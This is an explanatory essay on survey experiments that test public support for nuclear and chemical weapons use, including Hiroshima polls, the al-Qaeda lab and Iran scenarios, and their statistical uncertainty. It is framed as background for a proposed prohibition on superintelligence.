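# Survey experiments on the nuclear and chemical weapons taboos, and what they imply for a taboo on superintelligence

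## What a weapons taboo is and how a survey can test it

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The record on poison gas is longer and less consistent, but nearly every state has now joined a treaty that forbids it. One explanation for this restraint is that both weapons have become taboo: people feel so strongly that using them is wrong that they do not weigh the decision as they would for an ordinary airstrike. Another is that restraint has so far served governments' own interests. Since 2013, political scientists have tested the first explanation on ordinary citizens by giving random groups different versions of a war story and asking whether they would approve of a strike. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) was the first of these studies. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026)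 reports a series of such experiments that began in 2019, and concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war and that much depends on the context and the person.

A similar question now arises about superintelligence, AI that nobody has built yet and that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the backers, and the statement has since passed 71,000 signatures. Signing requires no sacrifice, but the weapons experiments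 are relevant to such a norm because they measure how support for a prohibition changes when breaking it promises an advantage, such as getting ahead of a rival.

### Two explanations of restraint

Political scientists call a standard of right and wrong conduct a norm. A taboo is an especially forceful norm against something dangerous, which people regard as simply not done. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She insists that the taboo is the belief about non-use, not the non-use itself. The distinction matters because eighty years without a nuclear strike are consistent with a taboo, but also with nobody having seen enough to gain from a strike.

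The taboo as Tannenwald describes it has a bright line. The smallest battlefield weapon lies on the forbidden side together with the largest bomb, and whoever crosses the line puts everyone in a new world. Over time the prohibition has also become something that people take for granted and no longer argue out afresh. She concedes that it is an odd taboo in some respects. The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep the bomb for the time being and prepare to use it, and when she wrote, no treaty explicitly banned nuclear use in the way that one banned chemical weapons. (A 2017 treaty now does, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.)

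Tannenwald uses history to argue that self-interest alone cannot explain the taboo. In the 1950s senior American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. A grass-roots movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb pressed for a ban on their use, and the American government resisted. If norms only reflected what powerful states want, this one should not have arisen. Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, might point to the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers, but Tannenwald dates the stalemate's influence to the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to emerge. In her account, the core of the taboo is an older moral intuition that it is wrong to kill noncombatants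 and to destroy to excess.

Accident plays a larger part in the history of gas. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, notes that diplomats at The Hague discussed asphyxiating shells before anyone had developed them. The American delegation rejected the ban, and one of its members remarked that its position was already attracting some odium. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas on the battlefield. Price attributes this partly to luck, since the circumstances that might have tempted them never arose, and he argues that non-use then strengthened the stigma, whatever the reasons for it. At a 1990 Senate hearing on Iraq's use of gas, a speaker reasoned that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them in the war, although nobody present knew why Germany had refrained.

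The rival account attributes restraint to concern about consequences rather than revulsion. T. V. Paul, whose 2009 book *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* gave the account its name, and Scott Sagan, one of the three researchers who ran the 2013 experiment, call this restraint a tradition of non-use. On this view, leaders hold back because a nuclear strike would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent that others could follow, perhaps against the country that set it. A leader who decided that the gain from a strike outweighed these consequences would have no further reason to hold back.

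Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, doubt that the two accounts exclude each other, and use "taboo" as shorthand for a strong aversion. They have a point, since Price's own history shows a precedent becoming a moral judgement, and Tannenwald grants that interests helped to build the nuclear taboo. The two accounts lead to different conduct only when breaking the rule would be advantageous.

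Internalization is the degree to which people hold a norm as their own and keep to it when breaking it would bring benefits. It is shallow when modest benefits overturn the norm. Someone who has never been offered a bribe, for example, knows rather little about their own honesty. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, the Blavatnik School of Government's announcement of a talk by Sagan, applies the word to American support for noncombatant immunity, the principle that attacks must not deliberately target civilians.

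If the public has internalized a taboo, few people should approve of a nuclear strike, and doubling its military advantage over the alternatives should barely change their number. If people judge by consequences, as the tradition account supposes, approval should rise with the advantage and fall when people expect other states to follow the example.

A mere aversion falls between these cases and is easy to confuse with a taboo. Suppose people prefer a conventional strike when both options would work equally well, but switch once the nuclear strike works sufficiently better. They dislike nuclear weapons and would give up some benefit to avoid them, whereas people who held a taboo would reject nuclear use however large the benefit. A researcher therefore needs to measure the gap in support between the two strikes when their benefits are equal, which either a taboo or a dislike could produce,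 and how quickly that gap closes as the nuclear strike's advantage grows, which distinguishes the two.

Whether public opinion is the right test of the taboo can be questioned. Tannenwald locates the taboo at the level of the international community and allows that countries have internalized it unevenly, so weak public support for it in one country would not refute her. But she also lists public opinion first among the things people say and write that count as evidence for the taboo, and it can only serve as evidence for the taboo if it could also count against it. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, published later in *International Organization*, a leading journal in the field, raises a broader objection. It grants that the experiments have produced an impressive, if contested, body of evidence, but argues that their underlying theory is faulty.

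### What the Hiroshima polls can and cannot settle

Before the experiments, the main evidence about the public came from pollsters, who have asked Americans repeatedly since the war whether it was right to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When Gallup first asked in late August 1945, 85% approved and 10% disapproved. Approval had dropped to 57% by 2005 and to 46% in a 2015 poll, according to *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, report that many scholars and political figures took this decline as compelling evidence that a nuclear taboo had emerged.

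The decline is real, but the famous comparison of 85% with 46% overstates it. The 46% comes from YouGov's *A-bomb legacy* (2015), which gives the question as whether the United States "made the right decision or the wrong decision". Within months of that poll, Pew Research Center's *70 years after Hiroshima, opinions have shifted on use of atomic bomb* (2015) put the share who called the bombings justified at 56%. Most of the ten-point gap comes from people who took neither side. The last column of the table shows this by giving favourable answers as a share of all favourable and unfavourable answers. Two newer polls, from YouGov (2020) and from Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025), continue the series, and the 1991 figure is from a *Detroit Free Press* survey that Pew cites.

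| Year | Pollster | Favourable answer | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Gallup | approve | 85% | 10% | 89% |
| 1991 | *Detroit Free Press* | justified | 63% | 29% | 68% |
| 2015 | Pew Research Center | justified | 56% | 34% | 62% |
| 2015 | YouGov | right decision | 46% | 29% | 61% |
| 2020 | YouGov | right | 39% | 33% | 54% |
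| 2025 | Pew Research Center | justified | 35% | 31% | 53% |

By this calculation, the two 2015 polls agree almost exactly. The calculation is rough, since people who say they are unsure might not split like the rest if pressed, but it does explain why the newest figure looks so dramatic. Pew Research Center points out that its 2025 question offered "Not sure" as an explicit answer, which its 2015 question did not, and a third of the 5,044 respondents chose it. The timing of the fall also fits poorly with steady moral change. Gallup found that approval had already fallen to 53% in 1990, and four more surveys up to 2005 put it between 53% and 59%, so this series shows no sign of the taboo's supposed growth over those fifteen years.

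The larger problem is that even a clear decline in approval would not distinguish a taboo from a calculation of costs and benefits. Gallup took its first poll about two weeks after the bombings, just after the Japanese emperor had announced his surrender. People with relatives in the Pacific had good reason to be grateful. People today answer the same question about a distant war against a country that is now an ally. Someone who weighed only costs and benefits, with no moral objection to nuclear weapons, could well have approved in 1945 and have doubts today.

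In Gallup (2005), 80% of Americans believed the bombs had saved American lives by shortening the war, but only 57% approved of the bombings. At least 23% must therefore have held this belief and still withheld their approval. They may have refused on moral grounds, which is what a taboo theorist is looking for, or they may have thought there was a better way to end the war. The old polls cannot distinguish these explanations because they never varied the alternatives. The CISAC summary favors the second explanation. It draws on a new survey that put alternative strategies to respondents, and concludes that most Americans still support the 1945 attacks but wish the government had explored other options.

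### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, the researcher writes two versions of a scenario, usually a short invented news report, that differ in only one respect, called the treatment. A computer randomly assigns each respondent to one version, everyone answers the same questions, and the researcher compares the two groups' answers.

Battistelli and Farruggia describe an experiment in which Janina Dill, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino showed people a mock newspaper article about a terrorist group in Libya preparing a chemical attack on the reader's own capital. In the article, a conventional strike has a 45% chance of destroying the target and a nuclear strike has a 90% chance, and either would kill 2,700 people. The difference in odds gives readers a military reason to choose the nuclear strike. A second version of the article in which the conventional strike also had a 90%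 chance would remove that reason.

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable. Both groups get about the same share of hawks, pacifists, veterans and students, and of people who differ in ways that nobody thought to measure. Each person has two potential answers, one for each version, but the researcher sees only one of them and so can't know the effect on that person. The researcher can still estimate the average effect, because each group's answers show roughly what the other group would have said if it had read the same version.

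In an invented example, 40% of 400 people approve after reading one version and 55% of another 400 approve after reading the other, so the estimated effect is 15 points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference tends to vary by chance, is the square root of (0.40 × 0.60 / 400 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 400), or about 3.5 points. The plausible range for the true effect is therefore roughly 8 to 22 points. A true effect of 15 points also means that at least 15 people in 100 would approve under one set of facts but not the other, so they hold no taboo against that strike, even if they might tell an ordinary pollster that they do.

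People's opposition to nuclear weapons can sound absolute in an ordinary poll. In January 2025 Battistelli and Farruggia asked 802 Italians to choose between two statements, and 81% chose the one saying that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them is always wrong. Only 10% thought their use was appropriate in certain cases. The two sociologists think polls measure a detached opinion, while experiments measure an attitude that emerges under emotional pressure. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that the taboo is strong. If people who said "always wrong" in a poll changed their minds as soon as a story gave them a reason to, it would be fair to say they had internalized the taboo only shallowly. The Italian survey gave its respondents no such reason, so it can't show whether they would change their minds.

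Experiments measure the difference between groups more reliably than the level of approval in either group. Random assignment lets us attribute the 15-point difference to the text, but it doesn't show that 55% of the public would approve of a real strike, since that figure depends on everything else in the story.

### Preferring a strike and approving of one

The level of support also depends on which question follows the story. A preference measure makes respondents choose between options, such as a nuclear and a conventional strike, and records the share who pick each. An approval measure asks whether they would approve if the government ordered the nuclear strike, or whether they approve of one it has already carried out. A respondent's answers to the two measures can seem to conflict, because she might choose the conventional strike herself but still back a president who chose the nuclear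 one.

The polls of 1945 include both kinds of question. Gallup's 85% measures approval. That September, the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans what they would have done if the decision had been theirs. According to Pew Research Center, 44% would have bombed one city at a time, 23% would have wiped out cities in general, 26% would have dropped the bomb somewhere without people, and 4% would not have used it. So about two-thirds would have chosen to bomb a city, while 85% approved of the president's decision to do so. The pattern was similar in 1995, when only 44% told Gallup they would have ordered the bombs dropped, although Gallup was still finding majority approval at the time. The polls also differ in wording, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect if some people defer to a decision they would not have made.

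A low preference for the nuclear option is weak evidence of a taboo, because people may just think the conventional option is good enough. High approval of a nuclear strike is strong evidence against a taboo, because people who regard an act as unthinkable should condemn it whoever orders it. Approval is also closer to the domestic reaction a president would worry about.

Answers also depend on whether respondents judge a strike before or after it happens. If they judge it in advance, they must consider the chance that it fails or leads to something worse. If they read that it has already happened, they usually know how it turned out, and may feel that criticism would let down the troops or the government during a war. The Gallup poll of August 1945 is an extreme case, because the war had just been won and the bombs were getting the credit. One experiment can therefore find 30% "support"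 for a nuclear strike and another 60% without the results conflicting, if the first counted people who would choose the strike and the second counted people who would stand by it afterwards.

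## How approval changes when a nuclear strike works better

Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and his two colleagues expected to find that Americans were strongly averse to nuclear weapons. Press explains in Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* that they wanted to know how large a military advantage a nuclear strike would need before people reluctantly accepted it. They therefore gave the nuclear strike a 90% chance of success in every version of their story and the conventional strike a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. As the conventional strike became less likely to succeed, respondents had to accept a greater risk of failure to avoid using a nuclear weapon.

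### The story and the questions

The polling firm YouGov/Polimetrix put together five groups of about 150 people, each meant to represent the American public. Respondents read a mock newspaper article about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons lab in Syria. Erik Voeten, a political scientist at Georgetown University, notes in Washington Monthly that the researchers chose Syria because Americans were largely indifferent to the country at the time. If the story had been set in Iran or North Korea, existing hostility toward those countries would have influenced the answers.

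*Is a Picture Worth 280 Characters?* (Harris and Lin-Greenberg, 2024) repeated the experiment with an updated article about a leaked report by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the scenario, smugglers have delivered centrifuges and low-enriched uranium to the lab, and al-Qaeda is within two weeks of a working bomb. The lab is in deeply buried bunkers, so destroying it would take either nearly a hundred conventional cruise missiles or two small nuclear ones. Either strike would kill about 1,000 Syrian civilians, and neither would put American troops at risk. If the strike fails, 50,000 to 70,000 American civilians would die. Respondents therefore have little to compare except the chance of success and the fact that one of the weapons is nuclear.

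Respondents then said how much they would approve if the United States decided to conduct the nuclear strike, on a six-point scale from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve", and answered the same question about the conventional strike. They also said which strike they would prefer if they had to choose. Neither scale has a neutral midpoint, so people without a firm view still had to choose a side.

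### Preference and approval at each level of advantage

The table gives both measures for each version of the lab story. The last row comes from a separate experiment with the same scenario, except that the nuclear strike killed far more civilians.

| Chance of success, nuclear / conventional | Syrian civilian deaths | Prefer the nuclear strike | Approve of the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | about equal | about 20% | 48% |
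| 90% / 70% | about equal | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| 90% / 45% | about equal | 68.6% | 77.2% |
| Nuclear twice as likely to succeed | 25,000 nuclear, 100 conventional | 39% | 52% |

All of these figures appear in Pacific Standard except the 20%, which is Press's "roughly 4 to 1" in favor of the conventional strike expressed as a share. The magazine seems to be mistaken in describing the approval figures as reactions to a strike that people learned about afterwards. Harris and Lin-Greenberg copied the approval question exactly from the original, and it asks about a strike the United States might decide to conduct. These respondents therefore knew only the odds of success, not whether the strike had worked.

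When both strikes were equally likely to succeed, four out of five people chose the conventional one, which suggests that most Americans do dislike nuclear weapons. (Voeten supposes that those who chose the nuclear strike wanted to send a message.) But almost half would have approved of the nuclear strike in the same scenario. So at least 28 people in 100 would not have chosen the nuclear strike themselves but would have approved if the government had. This approval is probably the hardest result in the table to reconcile with a taboo, since the conventional strike would have worked just as well.

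Lowering the conventional strike's chance of success from 90% to 70% raised the share who preferred the nuclear strike by about 31 points, and lowering it again to 45% added another 17. Press said it took very little to shift people's preferences.

The table also limits how many people can have held a strict taboo, meaning that they would reject nuclear use whatever the benefit. Anyone with such a taboo would have disapproved even when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, and only about 23% withheld approval in that version. Some of them may have objected to any attack on Syria, or to this one for practical reasons, so the share with an absolute objection to nuclear weapons was probably smaller.

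Press thinks the pattern has precedents outside surveys. He points out that before Pearl Harbor, the American government condemned the German bombing of London and the Japanese bombing of China as proof of the enemy's wickedness, and within a few years it was burning down Japanese cities. Similarly, he says, few Americans would have defended torture in 2000, but it became a respectable topic of debate within months of the September 11 attacks. Neither case is a controlled comparison, and a country at war changes in many ways at once. Still, they make it harder to dismiss the survey results as careless answers from people who know their choices have no consequences.

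### How much of this could be chance

The groups had only 150 people each, so the percentages are less precise than their decimal places make them look. Preference rose from 51.4% to 68.6%, a gap of 17.2 points. The standard error of that gap is about 5.6 points, the square root of (0.514 × 0.486 / 150 + 0.686 × 0.314 / 150). A range of about two standard errors in each direction would contain the true value in 95 of 100 such surveys, so the true gap is plausibly anywhere from 6 to 28 points. It is very unlikely to be zero, but it could be modest or very large.

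Applying the same calculation to the other figures supports some of the claims people have made about this experiment and weakens others:

- The jump in preference from about 20% to 51.4% is solid. The gap is 31 points, plus or minus 10.
- The claim that a majority preferred the nuclear strike once it had a 20-point advantage is not solid. A single group's share near 50% has a margin of about 8 points, so the true figure could be as low as 43% or as high as 59%.
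- The rise in approval from 48% to 55.7% could easily be chance, at 8 points plus or minus 11.
- The rise in approval from 55.7% to 77.2% is solid again, at 21 points plus or minus 10.

The first increase in the nuclear strike's advantage clearly changed which strike people would choose, but there is no good evidence that it changed whether they would approve of a nuclear strike. Approval was already high when the nuclear strike had no advantage, and it rose clearly only when the conventional strike became more likely to fail than to succeed. For someone concerned mainly with the domestic reaction to a nuclear strike, the high starting level matters more than the effect of the first increase.

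### Whether twenty points is a slight advantage

Pacific Standard calls the gap between 90% and 70% relatively slight, and Press's remark about the finger on the scale implies the same. This is questionable. A conventional strike with a 70% chance of success fails 30% of the time, which is three times as often as the nuclear strike. On the figures in the 2023 article, failure costs some 60,000 American lives (the middle of the stated range). The expected number of American deaths is the chance of failure times that cost:

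- nuclear strike: 0.10 × 60,000 = 6,000
- conventional strike at 70%: 0.30 × 60,000 = 18,000
- conventional strike at 45%: 0.55 × 60,000 = 33,000

If the original article gave similar figures, respondents who chose the conventional strike when it had a 70% chance of success were accepting about 12,000 more expected deaths among their compatriots. About half the group chose it. When the chance of success was 45%, the additional expected deaths rose to 27,000, and almost a third still chose the conventional strike.

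Few respondents will have worked out the expected deaths, and 70% may well have struck them as nearly as good as 90%. Press could therefore be right about how the choice felt. But internalization is shallow when *modest* benefits overturn a norm, and it's hard to call a benefit of this size modest. A person could be averse enough to nuclear weapons to accept a few thousand expected deaths and still switch in this experiment. The result excludes an unlimited aversion, at least for most people. To measure a limited aversion, the researchers would have needed a version in which the conventional strike had, say, an 85% chance of success. Without a version between 90% and 70%, nobody can say where in that interval people changed their minds.

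In the experiment with 25,000 civilian deaths, the nuclear strike was again about twice as likely to destroy the lab, but the conventional strike killed only 100 Syrians. In that experiment, 39% of people preferred the nuclear strike, some 30 points lower than when the deaths were about equal, and 52% approved of it, about 25 points lower. Pacific Standard stresses how many people accepted the nuclear strike despite the death toll, and Press says the result surprised him.

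The drop in support for the nuclear strike shows that many respondents cared about Syrian civilians, since the weapon was nuclear in both stories. If failure again meant some 60,000 American deaths, the nuclear strike would save about 27,000 American lives in expectation but kill 24,900 more Syrians. Someone who gave every life the same weight would have found the two options nearly equal. So the 39% didn't necessarily disregard foreign lives, although some of them may have.

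### Why opponents cite precedent

Press and colleagues conclude that Americans who oppose nuclear use seem to do so mainly because they fear setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Voeten agrees in a summary that most people who still chose the conventional strike gave this reason, not the moral one a taboo theorist would expect.

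The researchers count concern about setting a precedent as evidence against a taboo because it is a concern about consequences. People who refuse a nuclear strike on these grounds have weighed it and judged the long-term harm too great, which is how the tradition of non-use is supposed to work. They might change their minds if persuaded that other states would not follow the example, or if another state had already broken the tradition. On this reading, supporters and opponents of the strike differ less than it seems, because both judge it by its consequences. Supporters focus on whether it destroys the lab, while opponents focus on what happens in later wars.

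One can reasonably reply that worrying about precedent is part of upholding the norm. Nearly a hundred conventional missiles would kill as many Syrians as the two nuclear ones, yet hardly anyone would worry that firing them set a dangerous precedent. Two small nuclear missiles can set one only if people already put all nuclear weapons in a single category and believe that any use, however limited, endangers the rule against them. This is the bright line that Tannenwald describes. People who care about a rule also generally worry about precedents. A judge who refuses to bend a procedure for a deserving defendant will probably mention how later courts might use the exception, and nobody concludes that she lacks commitment to the law.

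The way the survey collects reasons gives this reply some support. In the 2023 questionnaire, people who preferred the conventional strike had to pick their most important reason from a list of six. Two of the reasons express something like a taboo, namely that using nuclear weapons is morally wrong and that "civilized countries don't use nuclear weapons". The other four concern precedent, America's reputation, civilian deaths and the lack of a military advantage. If the original list was similar, a respondent who felt moral revulsion and also feared the precedent could report only one of these, so the number of people who chose a moral reason is the minimum number who had one. The precedent answer also mentions only attacks on the United States and its allies, so someone who wanted to protect the rule for everybody's sake had no better option.

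The reasons respondents give are therefore weaker evidence than the changes in their preferences. Citing precedent shows that a norm exists, because people see nuclear weapons as a separate category and know that others do too, but it doesn't show that they have internalized the norm. A fare-dodger who stops because other passengers have begun to copy him also knows the rule and wants it to survive, but he would travel free again if nobody were looking. To distinguish concern about precedent from moral opposition, a researcher could, for example, tell half the respondents that the strike would remain secret. Opposition based on precedent should then fall sharply, while moral opposition should barely change.

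The answers about precedent come only from people who rejected the nuclear strike, so they can't explain why more than two-thirds of respondents preferred it when it was twice as likely to work. If the people who preferred the strike valued the precedent, they valued the better odds more.

### The 2023 re-run

This result was surprising and came from groups of 150, so it needed to be replicated. Harris and Lin-Greenberg, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeated the experiment in November 2023 with 1,793 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Their own aim, though, was to test whether people answer differently when an invented story looks like a real newspaper page, an effect many researchers work to achieve.

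The experiment varied three things at once. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had either the same chance or 45%. The story looked like a newspaper clipping or appeared as plain text, and it was either long or short. Each of the eight combinations went to a different group of roughly 220 people. This design is efficient because each comparison can use the whole sample. If the groups were about equal in size, some 900 people read that the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed, and another 900 read that the two strikes were equally likely to. The margin of error on a difference between two shares is then about 5 percentage points, compared with about 11 if only two of the eight groups were compared.

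The original effect appeared again ten years after the first publication, on a different survey platform. When the nuclear strike was more effective, Americans' approval of it was much higher, their approval of the conventional strike was lower, and they leaned more towards the nuclear option when they had to choose.

Harris and Lin-Greenberg compared the effect of the nuclear advantage among people who saw a newspaper clipping with its effect among people who saw plain text. The difference was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This estimate carries the sampling error of four groups instead of two, so they could have missed a slight influence of the format. But the 2013 result evidently did not depend on presenting the story as news.

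The re-run confirms that people respond to a large advantage, but it had no version in which the conventional strike had a 70% chance of success. It therefore did not test the smaller advantage, on which the finger-on-the-scale claim depends. The participants were volunteers from Prolific, and the sample overrepresented Black Americans and underrepresented top earners. This matters more for the level of approval than for the difference between randomly assigned groups.

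The two versions of the article differed in wording as well as in the odds. When the nuclear strike had the advantage, the headline said it offered "dramatically increased chances" of destroying the lab, and the military report called it far more effective. Some respondents may have taken this as the generals' recommendation and followed it, although the article states that the report recommends no specific course of action.

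A less noticed finding is that respondents who read that the nuclear strike was much more effective were much less likely to think such an event could happen in the real world. They were also more likely to say they would look for further information if they heard about it. Both reactions suggest that some of the approval depended on people accepting the story's premises for the sake of the question. In a real crisis, they might first doubt that a conventional strike would work so poorly or that the intelligence was so certain.

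The effect of a military advantage is still the best-supported finding here, since it appears in both the original study and a much larger replication. The share of people who then support the nuclear strike is far less settled. In a 2026 experiment that compared six weapons, most respondents refused the nuclear strike even though it was more effective.

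## How people weigh their own soldiers' lives against foreign civilians

In the al-Qaeda story, no American soldiers were at risk, and the Syrian civilians died as a side effect of destroying a bunker. Two of its three authors, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, later wrote a harsher story in which the United States bombs a city to kill its civilians, which saves the lives of American soldiers. Defenders of the Hiroshima bombing usually describe President Truman's choice this way. The story tests the nuclear taboo and noncombatant immunity together.

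Noncombatant immunity comes from just war theory, a long tradition of thought about the ethics of war. OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force* describes it alongside two other principles. Proportionality requires commanders to weigh the harm to foreign civilians against what an operation contributes to winning the war. Due care requires soldiers to try to limit accidental civilian deaths, even at somewhat greater risk to themselves. Anyone who held strictly to noncombatant immunity would reject the bombing of the city, however many soldiers it saved.

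### A war modeled on 1945

The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) summarizes the mock news article that respondents read. The United States catches Iran violating a nuclear agreement and imposes severe sanctions. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor, though the article does not mention this. American aircraft destroy Iran's nuclear sites, air defenses and air force, but Iran refuses to surrender unconditionally, and the president orders an invasion. After a few months the invasion has stalled and 10,000 American soldiers are dead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the president two options. He can press on to Tehran, in which case another 20,000 Americans will die, or he can bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrendering.

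In July 2015, a representative sample of 780 Americans read one of several versions of the story. The strike on Mashhad was either nuclear, killing 100,000 or 2 million civilians, or conventional, killing 100,000. Respondents said which option they preferred, and then whether they would support a president's decision to bomb the city even if they would have chosen otherwise. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble 2017) reports the results for another version, which added a peace deal as a third option.

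| Strike on Mashhad | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per soldier saved | Prefer the strike | Approve if the president orders it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 5 | 67% | above the nuclear figures |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 5 | 55.6% | just over 59% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 100 | 47.7% | just over 59% |
| Nuclear, with a peace deal also on offer | 100,000 | 5 | 40.3% | – |

Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) quotes Sagan as calling the approval of 2 million deaths the study's most shocking finding. It is shocking, but approval should be read alongside what respondents preferred. A small majority, 52.3%, would rather have continued the invasion than kill 2 million people, so at least 11 respondents in 100 approved of a strike they would not have chosen. With 100,000 deaths, that minimum falls to about 3 in 100.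 The larger death toll made some people less willing to choose the strike, but apparently not less willing to support a president who ordered it.

If the 780 respondents were split evenly among the three main versions, each group had 260 people, or fewer if the peace-deal group was drawn from the same total. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is then about 9 or 10 points. The 11-point gap between the conventional and nuclear strikes is just large enough to distinguish from chance, but the 8-point gap between 100,000 and 2 million deaths is too small.

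### The weapon or the killing

The conventional version helps separate objections to killing civilians from objections to nuclear weapons. In it, 33% of respondents refused to kill 100,000 civilians with ordinary bombs. When the weapon was nuclear and the death toll stayed the same, about 44% refused. The nuclear weapon therefore added about 11 points, and most of the opposition to the nuclear strike would have existed without it.

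Those 11 points are the closest measure of a nuclear taboo in this experiment, but they include opposition that had other causes, perhaps fear of fallout over neighboring countries or of a precedent that others would follow. The Journalist's Resource reports that most people who opposed the strikes judged them unethical, and that this share did not differ significantly between the nuclear and conventional versions. Sagan and Valentino infer that norms against nuclear weapons add little to the aversion to killing civilians. They may be right, but the comparison covers only the minority who opposed the strikes, perhaps 200 people in all, and only a large difference would be statistically significant in a group that small.

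Adding 1.9 million deaths lowered preference for the strike by 8 points, while changing the weapon lowered it by 11. The estimates are too imprecise to show which effect was larger. Still, their comparable size is remarkable, since the added deaths exceed the population of most American cities.

### The price of a soldier's life

The larger strike kills 2 million civilians to save 20,000 soldiers, or 100 civilians for each soldier saved, while the smaller strike kills five for each soldier saved. About 60% of Americans approved of each strike. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told a Harvard audience that the difference in approval was statistically insignificant but politically very significant.

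The survey's scenario set the ratio at a hundred Iranian civilians killed for each American soldier saved, so 60% approval of the strike doesn't show that 60% of Americans value foreign lives at that rate. Some who approved were deferring to the president. Others may have assumed that an invasion would also kill many Iranians, which would make the strike's additional death toll lower than the ratio implies. Preference is a better measure of the trade people would make themselves, and 47.7% preferred the strike at a hundred to one.

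Suppose that people did decide by weighing lives. Let *w* be the value a person places on one Iranian civilian, with an American soldier counting as 1. She should choose the strike if *w* times the number of civilians killed is less than 20,000:

- With 100,000 deaths, she chooses the strike if *w* is below 20,000 / 100,000, or one-fifth.
- With 2 million deaths, she chooses it if *w* is below 20,000 / 2,000,000, or one-hundredth.

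The preference figures imply that about 44% of the public value an Iranian civilian's life at more than a fifth of an American soldier's, about 48% at less than a hundredth, and only 8% at anything in between. Given the size of the samples, the share in between could be as small as zero or as large as 17%. Even 17% would be surprisingly low, because if people held such values at all, one would expect many of them to value a foreign life at a tenth or a twentieth of a compatriot's.

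More likely, most respondents made no such calculation. People who think it wrong to bomb a city will refuse at either death toll, and people who think a country at war must bring its soldiers home by any means will accept at either. Another possible explanation is what Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, calls psychic numbing. People's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so 2 million deaths feel much like 100,000.

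*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, by Slovic and colleagues, tests whether people who choose a nuclear strike care how many foreign civilians it kills. Respondents first chose between invading Iran and a single nuclear strike. Later they chose among the invasion, a strike that would kill 100,000 people, and a strike that would kill 2 million. Of the 338 people who had originally chosen to kill 2 million, 259 switched to the smaller strike and another 23 switched to the invasion. Most of them evidently cared whether 1.9 million more Iranians died, but had not considered that a sufficient reason to send soldiers into Tehran instead.

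Seeing both strikes together also persuaded some people who had refused. Among those who first saw only the larger strike, total support for nuclear use rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. The researchers attribute this to comparison, which makes killing 100,000 people seem more acceptable next to killing 2 million. But some of the increase doesn't need that explanation, because a person can consistently reject 2 million deaths and accept 100,000. In the group that judged the smaller strike on its own, 31.6% chose it, which suggests that such people account for about 4 of the 12 points. The other 8 probably come from the comparison, or from the wording, which presented the new strikes as a revised military plan.

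### How few soldiers are enough

People might set aside even a deeply held norm to save 20,000 soldiers, so the same researchers varied that number. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 2,957 Americans through Prolific, in fourteen groups of roughly 200 to 245 people. Depending on the group, the ground war would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 more American troops, and a nuclear strike would prevent all of those deaths. Two groups read only that the war was causing political tension and public opposition, with no figure for American deaths. The United States would eventually win in every version.

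When the story mentioned no troop losses, 13.8% of respondents chose the strike that killed 100,000 people and 14.8% chose the strike that killed 2 million. When it mentioned losing 100 soldiers, more than 20% chose a nuclear strike, accepting at least 1,000 civilian deaths per soldier, or 20,000 in the larger strike. Support rose with the number of soldiers, reaching 50% for the smaller strike and 35.9% for the larger at 40,000 soldiers.

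These results qualify the claim that the public ignores foreign deaths. At low troop losses the two strikes were about equally popular, as they nearly were in 2015. Support differed once troop losses reached about 8,000, and at 40,000 the gap was 14 points, with a margin of error of about 10. One respondent thought it acceptable to kill 100,000 foreigners to save 40,000 Americans, but thought 2 million too many. People like him do weigh lives, though perhaps more by whether the ratio looks reasonable than by giving each life a fixed value.

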